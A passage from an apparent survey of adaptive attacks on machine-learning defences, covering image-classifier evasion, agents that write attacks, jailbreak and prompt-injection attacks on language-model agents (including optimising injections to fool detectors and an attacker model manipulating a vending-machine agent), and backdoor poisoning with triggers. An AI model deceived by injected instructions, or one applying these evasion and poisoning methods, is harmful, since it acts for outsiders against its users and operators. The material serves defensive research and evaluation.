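Unlike Athalye and colleagues, who had to invent new techniques, the team needed only well-known tools. Designers had often tested their defences with attacks that had broken earlier ones, without asking whether those attacks still fitted. One of the thirteen defences, a detector proposed in 2019, shows the problem. It adds random noise to an image and checks whether the model's class scores change much. Ordinary images pass because their scores are fairly stable. The detector catches images produced by PGD because the model is abnormally confident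 in the wrong answer, and noise reduces that confidence sharply. It also catches images altered by the smallest changes that fool the model, because these images lie close to the boundary between two classes and noise often tips them back.

The detector used random noise, so its designers tested it with PGD averaged over that noise. Averaging made the wrong answer more stable, but PGD still pushed the model's confidence far too high, and the paper claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of the images. Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal of the attack. They took an ordinary image of another class, recorded the model's scores for it, and altered the image under attack until its scores matched. The detector caught 17% of these images. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, and the model misclassified every image.

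In another of the thirteen defences, the code took the exponential of the model's scores and then the logarithm of the result. Mathematically this changes nothing, but on a computer it made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these two operations was enough to break the defence.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against evasion attacks to be ineffective.

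### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, hid the gradient on purpose. Their defence, also one of the thirteen, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer of a neural network and sets the rest to zero. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, k is a tenth of the number of outputs in the layer.

Suppose a layer has the outputs 3.1, 2.9, 2.8, 1.0 and 0.4, and k is 2, so it keeps the two largest and sets the rest to zero. The next layer receives 3.1, 2.9, 0, 0, 0. A tiny change to the image might raise the third output from 2.8 to 2.95, and the next layer then receives 3.1, 0, 2.95, 0, 0. This happens in layer after layer, so the loss jumps as the image changes. The gradient describes the loss only over the short stretch before the next jump.

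Xiao and colleagues tested the defence with gradient-based attacks, which mostly failed. They also tried a transfer attack, which used adversarial examples prepared on a separately trained copy of the network, and considered it the strongest attack that doesn't use the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if their training starts from different random weights, and even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. The original evaluation left out attacks that query the defended network directly and use only its scores or labels. It also stopped the gradient-based attacks after 20 to 40 steps and did not repeat them from new starting points.

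Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They plotted the model's scores as they gradually moved an image in a random direction. The scores stayed roughly level, jumped, and levelled off again, although the largest change was only 0.1%.

The better attack ignores this fine structure. At each step, it estimates the average slope of the loss around the current image from 20,000 random changes, each about as large as the budget allows. This average shows the broader trend in the loss, which the slope at a single point does not. Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack for 100 steps, so it evaluates the network about two million times per image.

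| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | Accuracy that the paper claimed | Accuracy under the better attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The second row is the more damaging result, because adversarial training usually provides real robustness and adding k-Winners-Take-All removed almost all of it. Training on attacked images helps only if the attack used in training finds images that fool the network. If the defence blocks that attack, the network trains on harmless images and does not learn to resist dangerous ones. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several of the other defences whose designers had combined them with adversarial training.

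### Counting the worst attack on each image

No single attack is best against every image, so a careful evaluation uses several. The way in which the evaluator combines their results can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that attacks A and B each fool the model on 40% of the images, and that no image falls to both:

| Share of images | Attack A | Attack B | Attacker who tries both |
|---|---|---|---|
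| 40% | Model fooled | Model correct | Model fooled |
| 40% | Model correct | Model fooled | Model fooled |
| 20% | Model correct | Model correct | Model correct |
| **Accuracy** | **60%** | **60%** | **20%** |

An evaluator who reports the result of the better attack gives an accuracy of 60%. But an attacker with access to the model can run both attacks on an image and keep whichever works, which leaves 20%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting success image by image:

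robust accuracy = the mean, over images x, of the minimum, over attacks a, of correct(a, x),

where correct(a, x) is 1 if the model still labels x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Taking the minimum after the mean would give 60% again. The order matters for the same reason that the maximum sits inside the expected value in the formula for worst-case risk.

The two figures differ only if the attacks succeed on different images. If A and B fooled the model on the same 40% of images, the accuracy would be 60% by either method, so Carlini and colleagues see little value in running several nearly identical attacks. Comparing attacks image by image also helps expose hidden gradients, because an attack that uses the gradient should rarely fail on an image where an attack without it succeeds.

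Attack results on randomised models need more careful interpretation, because a model that errs at random on one query in a thousand will err at least once in 3,000 tries about 95% of the time, even if nobody has altered the image. Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar effect in a defence that estimates its scores by random sampling. Trying a few thousand random changes per image pushed its accuracy on handwritten digits below 50%. They traced the drop to the variance of the score estimates rather than the changes themselves.

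### Adversarial training

Adversarial training held up when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. Ordinary training picks the network weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case risk on that data instead:

minimise over θ the mean over (x, y) of [max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)],

where δ is any change within the budget. Where Goodfellow and colleagues had used their single-step attack for the inner maximum, Madry and colleagues used PGD, in a paper presented at ICLR 2018. For each batch of training images, the developer first runs PGD against the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With ten attack steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

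The designers had checked their adversarially trained network for every sign of hidden gradients listed by Athalye and colleagues, whose own attacks did not contradict the published accuracy. Still, adversarial training does not prove that a network is robust. PGD does not always find the worst change, so the network may have weaknesses that the attack missed in training. Carlini and colleagues warn against using the same attack for training and testing. Protection against one kind of change also carries over only partly to others.

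RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks progress since then. It tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all of them. If an attack designed for a particular model does better, the leaderboard also lists the lower figure. In April 2026 it included these models for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255:

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy |
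|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training of Madry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Top-ranked model (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Top-ranked model with MeanSparse added (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

Robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 percentage points since 2018. Much of the improvement came from larger networks and more training data, including 300 million synthetic images for the top-ranked model. Wu, Song and colleagues report a slightly higher 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, for a network of a different design tested only against AutoAttack. Accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100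 classes, the best figure on the leaderboard is 42.66%.

Adaptive attacks change the ranking in the rows where the last two columns differ. MeanSparse adds a step to a finished network that suppresses small variations inside it. Under AutoAttack, this step appears to make the top-ranked model 1.6 points more robust. When the attacker uses BPDA to get past the step, the model is 0.6 points less robust than without it. The neural ODE (a network whose last stage solves a differential equation) also builds on an adversarially trained model, and it also appeared more robust than that model in a standard test. The underlying model keeps 66.56% accuracy under attack on its own, but an attack designed for the neural ODE, using adversarial examples prepared on the underlying model, reduces the neural ODE's accuracy to 64.20%.

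A reader who looks only at AutoAttack figures can therefore pick the wrong model. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names the MeanSparse model as the most robust for CIFAR-10 because of its 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. His main concern is how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust. The 98 models he compares for this threat model average 53.44% under AutoAttack and 87.49% without an attack, and the second figure is 7.6 points lower than the average for ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The best recent models have narrowed this gap, but an attacker can still fool even the top-ranked one on more than a quarter of the photographs.

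### Randomised smoothing

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. The best known is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The defender adds separately drawn Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value in the image. The smoothed model predicts the class that an ordinary network outputs most often across such noisy copies.

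Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer then cannot change as long as the size of the attacker's change is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is (0.5/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.1)) ≈ 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)), or about 0.64.

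The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap. An attacker who changes the image by r shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by r. For any network, the probability of the top class is then still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and that of the runner-up is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.3 leaves the top class with at least 75% and the runner-up with at most 25%. The guarantee ends at 0.64, where both limits reach 50%.

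Adapting to the defence does not help an attacker within this radius, because the guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the change. Averaging over the noise, which defeats most random defences, does not help either, because the certificate already applies to that average. The maintainers of RobustBench generally want models without randomness or optimisation loops, because these often only obstruct gradient-based attacks. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees, citing the work of Cohen and colleagues as an example.

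The guarantee is limited. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 photograph has a size of about 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 does not cover the usual threat model. Noise with σ = 0.5, half the full brightness range, also makes the network classify fewer images correctly. The defender has to estimate p_A from many noisy copies, with a small chance of error. Even if 1,000 copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above about 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.23. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong.

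Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs apply only to particular images, not to how the model treats others. In 2019 they also noted that the best defences without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness. One entry on the RobustBench leaderboard illustrates the trade-off between provable robustness and accuracy. The network was trained to be easy to verify (by a method other than smoothing), and its accuracy under attack is proven to be at least 32.24%. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so a better attack could lower it by at most another 0.4 percentage points. But the network classifies only 44.73% of images correctly when nobody attacks it.

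### Automating the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the thirteen defences they studied that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen and each attack needed tuning by someone who understood the defence. Attacks already relied heavily on automation, though. Nasr and colleagues recall that, for images, the best approach was usually for a person to write some code and let it run, which left open whether a machine could also write the code.

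Carlini, Rando and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to test this with language models. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code, but could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of effort. This left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, where the code is short and clean. A language-model agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, which it must alter within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its normal value.

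General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues then wrote an agent that splits the work into four steps. Running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The newer model got this far with the 51 real ones:

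| Step | Defences for which the agent completed it |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Fool the model with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Fool the model with full PGD | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the agent had attacked anything. Old software was a major obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library. People struggle with this step too. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences of 2018 as attacking them.

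Most of the other failures involved the gradient. In one case the agent could not differentiate a step and wrote a substitute that returned the sum of the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence gave misleading gradients, the agent never found the right remedy, and even giving it the paper that had already broken the defence did not help significantly. These failures fit the view of Tramèr and colleagues, who thought that working out why an attack fails is the part that needs a person.

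However, the results improved within months. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Neither version covers a model from 2026, and the newest model in the public logs from Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the 37% probably understates what they can do now. Similarly, agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods, although they did significantly worse without a library of those methods to build on.

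The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is therefore only partly true. Testing with a fixed set of attacks still overestimates the robustness of some defences, as the MeanSparse and neural ODE results show. But fitting an attack to a defence no longer always requires an expert, because an agent can read the code and write the attack itself. The 37% figure calls for some caution because some of the defences had published breaks that the models may have seen in training, and the benchmark's versions may be simpler than the originals. The agents also followed a sequence of steps laid out by experts.

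Cost is unlikely to deter such attackers. In the first version of the benchmark, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. Designers can run the same agents against their own defence before publication, and *Claudini* recommends making this a minimum requirement for any evaluation.

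## Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

Attacks on language models use text instead of altered pixels. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces content its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts for the outsider instead of its user. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an AI agent, meaning that it can use tools to take actions such as sending messages or deleting files.

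Prompt injection is possible because a model receives all its input as text. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes how software joins the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents into a single sequence. The model can distinguish its user's request from an order in a stranger's email only by the wording.

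Adaptive attacks had become a routine test of image defences by 2020, but designers of language-model defences mostly went back to static tests or ran general-purpose attacks without adjusting them to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2026. They attacked twelve defences of four kinds:

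- Prompting defences change the text around the input. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt that an algorithm has optimised against known jailbreaks.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model to resist by training it on examples of attacks.
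- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate detectors that block whatever they classify as an attack.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check whose details the attacker supposedly does not know.

All the attacks repeat four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each works against the defended model, selects the most promising, and updates the method or the pool of candidates. The four families of attack differ mainly in who or what proposes the candidates.

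A gradient attack uses the model's weights to estimate which tokens (words or parts of words) to swap. These estimates are unreliable because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. The standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise about 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defence, RPO.

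The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write the attacks. In each session, this model made five attempts and received the response and the score after each. The researchers ran 32 sessions per case and adjusted the model's weights to favour attempts that had scored well.

The search attack keeps a pool of candidates and uses a language model to rewrite the better ones, without changing the weights. It is limited to 800 queries per case. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10, because recording only success or failure would not show which failures came close.

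In the fourth family of attacks, people write prompt injections by hand and watch how the agent responds. More than 500 people did this in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

### Static tests and adaptive ones

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, calendars, travel bookings and team chat. The table compares AgentDojo's static attack with the search attack on 80 cases. The underlying model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where the defence, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model.

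| Defence | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

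The static attack succeeded in 1% of cases against Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign, while the search succeeded in 99%. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks.

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it in place the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence (last column). A filter that blocks a lot of harmless text will also stop some attacks, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the remaining protection would survive if someone tuned the filters to a tolerable rate of false alarms.

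A static attack's low success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without any defence, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. Any defence added to that model would therefore have passed the static test perfectly. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini to 47%. The researchers expect a larger budget to close this gap, but they did not test it.

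The other four defences did no better. Reinforcement learning produced jailbreaks in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it made StruQ output the attacker's chosen phrase every time. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one assigned, such as detecting spam instead of judging the mood of a text. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

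### The value of knowing the defence

MELON can be used to measure what an attacker gains by knowing how a defence works. It runs the agent twice on the same material, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the agent takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the material probably caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. To avoid detection, an attack therefore has to trigger its action in one run but not the other.

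On Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded against MELON in 23% of cases. The search attack reached 76% without being told about the defence, because trial and error turned up injections that happened to work only in the real run. When the researchers gave the attacking model a full description of MELON, it quickly found how to make an injection depend on the task, and the success rate rose to 95%. Most of the increase therefore came from reacting to the system's answers, but knowing the design cut the attacker's failure rate from 24% to 5%.

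Knowledge of the system helped attackers more in an earlier study with weaker models. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. They gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence, and tailored a gradient attack to each defence. All eight defences failed, with attack success rates above 50% on 100 test cases.

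To get past a detector, for instance, their attack minimises a combined loss

α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect,

where L_attack is low when the agent begins the attacker's action, L_detect is low when the detector calls the text harmless, and α sets the balance between the two. One detector had flagged 61% of ordinary injections. After this optimisation it flagged 1% of them in the tests with Vicuna and 10% with Llama.

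Part of the attackers' success came from optimisation in general and not from fitting the attack to the defence. For two of the defences, Zhan and colleagues separated these effects by also trying strings that they had optimised against an undefended agent:

| Defence | Agent | Attack optimised without the defence | Attack fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
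| Filter for improbable text | Llama-3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing the input | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing the input | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 54% |

The filter works against ordinary GCG because that method produces gibberish, to which a language model assigns very low probability. An attacker who knows about the filter switches to a method that produces readable text. Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defences or measure how much each defence disturbs normal use.

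### People and programs

Nasr and colleagues tested 29 combinations of task, model and defence with both a search attack and a contest for human attackers. The search attack succeeded against 69% of these combinations, and at least one contestant succeeded against each of them.

This comparison favours the human attackers, because up to several hundred of them worked on each case, while the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse. A fairer conclusion is that a skilled person and a good program were about equal in 2025, and that a crowd found attacks that one run of the program missed.

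The participants did not know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. They succeeded by watching the agent and trying again, though MELON made this much harder. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reduced the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. Other defences had no consistent effect, and submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%).

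### Learning from the answers

How much do attackers gain from seeing a model's replies? Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, set up 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another over as many as 15 rounds. The defender starts afresh in each round, while the attacker remembers its earlier attempts and the replies. Three models took both roles:

| Defender | Attack succeeds in the first round | Attack succeeds within 15 rounds |
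|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rates were still rising when the experiment stopped. Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in an abstract they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The size of the gap depends partly on the scenarios, which the researchers revised to allow attacks that develop over several rounds.

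An attacker with 15 attempts would be more likely to succeed than an attacker with one, even if it learned nothing between attempts. To control for this, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts but no memory of previous ones. In three scenarios, attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without memory won none.

An experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, however, seems to show that attackers gain more from repeated attempts than from adapting to the model's replies. They attacked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 100 harmful requests. Fixed prompts succeeded on 33 of them. An attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 72 when able to read the replies and on 70 when not. With a defence that checks both input and output, the numbers were 11, 48 and 41 respectively.

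The two results are compatible. Bayoumi's attacker learned that each attempt had failed and could try something else, whereas the attackers without memory in the other experiment started afresh each time. Almost any change of approach may also be enough to defeat a small model, while a strong one may require the attacker to find a particular weakness. In OpenAI experiments that support this explanation, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) found that an attacker refining its attempts in sequence beat one making the same number of independent attempts against a GPT-5 series model, and that the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

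What an attacker learns from one model may not apply to another. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, the attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the same model and 12% of trials on a different model. Testing a new model only with attacks collected from older ones therefore understates what an attacker could do to it.

Testing only with fixed prompts can also mislead a developer choosing between defences. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bayoumi and colleagues found that fixed prompts succeeded about as often against Spotlighting (7.0%) as against a simple reminder to be safe (8.0%). When the attacker had ten attempts, the success rate was 31.3% against Spotlighting and 16.3% against the reminder.

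The operator of a service can take away some of the attacker's advantage by remembering earlier rounds of the attack. In another test by Jain and colleagues, this cut the attack success rate from 57% to 31%. But it only helps if the attacker can't open a new session.

### How far to trust the success rates

The twelve defences cannot be ranked by their attack success rates, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could. An attack may count as successful in one test if the model gives a forbidden answer, in another if it outputs a fixed phrase, and in a third if it sends an unauthorised email. The researchers also picked the attack they expected to work best against each defence.

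The attackers' generous computing power is a weak objection to the search attack's results, because the median successful search against the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed between 14 and 46 queries. The attackers' access to information was perhaps more generous, since the search could see each filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't.

Automated scoring also causes errors. In one run against StruQ, the attacking model got a high score by repeating a string many times. This worked because language models tend to continue repetitions, and it had nothing to do with the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for such tricks, and human judges settled disputed cases in the contest. Bayoumi and colleagues used a single classifier to decide whether replies were harmful, so their absolute rates include the classifier's mistakes.

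Errors that make a defence look stronger than it is are harder to notice. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a defence against prompt injection and tried to test it with an attack that learns from rewards. The reward stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defence, so the attack had nothing to learn from, and the paper does not treat its failure as evidence of robustness. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier attacks based on reinforcement learning fail against the leading models for the same reason. Image defences that hide gradients cause a similar problem.

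### Models of 2026

Developers have since made their models much harder to deceive. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They broke every model, but the share of successful attempts ranged from 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Successes grew in step with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that most real attackers would know less.

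Low-effort attacks have also become less effective. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Attacks that queried GPT-5 directly still succeeded about 5% of the time.

OpenAI built an adaptive attacker, GPT-Red, by training it against a range of defending models that improved at the same time. It found more successful injections than human contestants had. It also manipulated a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red succeeded against that model less than 4% of the time. Using the same attacker for training and testing can make a defence look better than it is. On attacks and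 tasks that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6's rate of resistance ranged from just over half to 89%.

A test from November 2026 shows how much such figures depend on the attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 agents search for injections together, sharing notes and their best results. The agents could make 320 queries per scenario in total. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which they succeeded:

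| Target | Attacker Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 93% | 95% | 99% |

Testing Gemini 4 Argon with only the weaker attacker would have found no successful attacks, and attacks carried over from the human contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. But an attacker as capable as the target succeeded in a third of the scenarios.

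These rates are probably higher than an outsider could achieve against the finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences Google places around its models. They also chose harmless goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor, so the model could not refuse the action as dangerous. In a separate test on AgentDojo, where the goals are malicious and Google's other defences were active, a different attacker succeeded in only 6 of 80 cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with up to 25 queries each.

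### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Some researchers have stopped relying on the model to recognise attacks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety with current language models. It proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, the surrounding system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action, even if it deceives the model.

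The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The system turns the user's request into a plan, written as a small program, before any untrusted text can influence it. For example, if a user asks an assistant to find the time of a meeting in an email and add it to the calendar, the plan is to open the email, extract the time and create the calendar entry. If the email also contains an instruction to forward private files, the system does not forward them, because the plan has no step for doing so.

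A fixed plan does not control what information passes through its steps. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its origin and checks every action against a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary permissions. If permission to send email is the only control, an injection can make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. A check on the data's origin can block that message while allowing others.

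Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defences because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen cases. The failure of the twelve defences is therefore not evidence against this approach. Like a certificate for an image classifier, the protection holds however cleverly the attacker words the injection, but it covers only certain kinds of harm. In the calendar example, the sender of the email can still give a false time. The approach also does little against jailbreaks, where the attacker wants the harmful text itself.

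The main drawback is reduced usefulness. An agent cannot plan ahead if the user asks it to carry out whatever tasks a colleague has listed in an email, because the steps depend on text it has not yet read. Nasr and colleagues say that such defences suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce how much an agent can do. The software that enforces the plan can also have weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the use of a restricted form of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. For a fair test, Nasr and colleagues suggest choosing tasks in which the agent's next step depends partly on what it reads, because an attacker could still influence that step.

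## Targeted poisoning and how few examples it needs

A poisoner, too, can have a narrow goal, such as causing a mistake on a single input or planting a single hidden behaviour. The contractor who wanted to keep a competitor's bid out of one inbox had such a goal.

### What an accuracy test misses

Let T be the set of inputs on which the poisoning changes the model's answer. The poisoning can lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs by at most Pr[T], the probability that such an input belongs to T. If the contractor's target makes up one email in 100,000, the error rate rises by at most 0.001 percentage points, and a random test can easily miss a failure that rare.

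A backdoor is even harder to find this way. Here T is the set of inputs that contain the trigger, and the attacker can pick a trigger that practically never occurs in ordinary data. Pr[T] is then close to zero, so even a huge held-out test is unlikely to include one. The developer would have to guess the trigger to see the fault. Researchers who study backdoors therefore report both the accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger, and a successful attack scores high on both.

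### A backdoor in a face recognition system

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who wants a door camera to mistake him for a colleague with access to the building. He does not know the model's design and cannot see its training data. He can only slip a few labelled photographs into that data, as a dishonest member of the team that collects it could.

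The attacker picks a trigger, such as a pair of purple sunglasses, and pastes it onto photographs of various people. He labels every one of these photographs with the colleague's name and adds them to the training data. The developer then trains the model as usual, and the attacker puts on the sunglasses. To make the trigger harder to notice in the training data, he can blend it into each photograph:

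poisoned image = α · trigger + (1 − α) · photograph.

With α = 0.2, the trigger is faint. The attacker can use a stronger version later, when nobody is inspecting the images.

Chen and colleagues tested this on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no poisoning) | 0 | – | 97.83% |
| One person's photograph, with slight noise | 5 | 100% | 97.50% to 97.85% |
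| Purple sunglasses | 57 | About 90% | 97.5% to 98.0% |
| Random pattern over the whole image, α = 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use | 115 | 97.43% | 97.82% |

Accuracy on clean images does not reveal the attack. Wrong triggers, such as a different pair of glasses, never activated the backdoor, so a tester would be unlikely to find it by accident.

The number of images needed depends heavily on the trigger. When the researchers faintly blended large black-framed glasses into 57 training images, the attack succeeded only 7.25% of the time. They suggest that the purple sunglasses work better because they cover more of the face. With 577 images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with every pair of glasses they tried. It also worked with real sunglasses in front of a real camera, though less reliably. For two of five volunteers, 40 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed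 in every photograph, but 200 were not enough for the other three.

The 57 poisoned images are only about 0.01% of the training data, but they would make up about a tenth of the images labeled with the colleague's name, because the data set has only about 470 images of the average person. Nearly every training image that contains those sunglasses would also have that label. In Kearns and Li's argument, the adversary had to match the genuine copies of the disputed bid one for one, but a trigger that is absent from the clean data has no genuine copies to match.

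### Getting poisoned data into a training set

The attacker in this experiment needed someone inside the company. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could poison data that developers collect from the web.

The first attack exploits the delay between indexing images and downloading them. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, because copyright, privacy and storage costs discourage the maintainers from distributing the pictures. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the same addresses.

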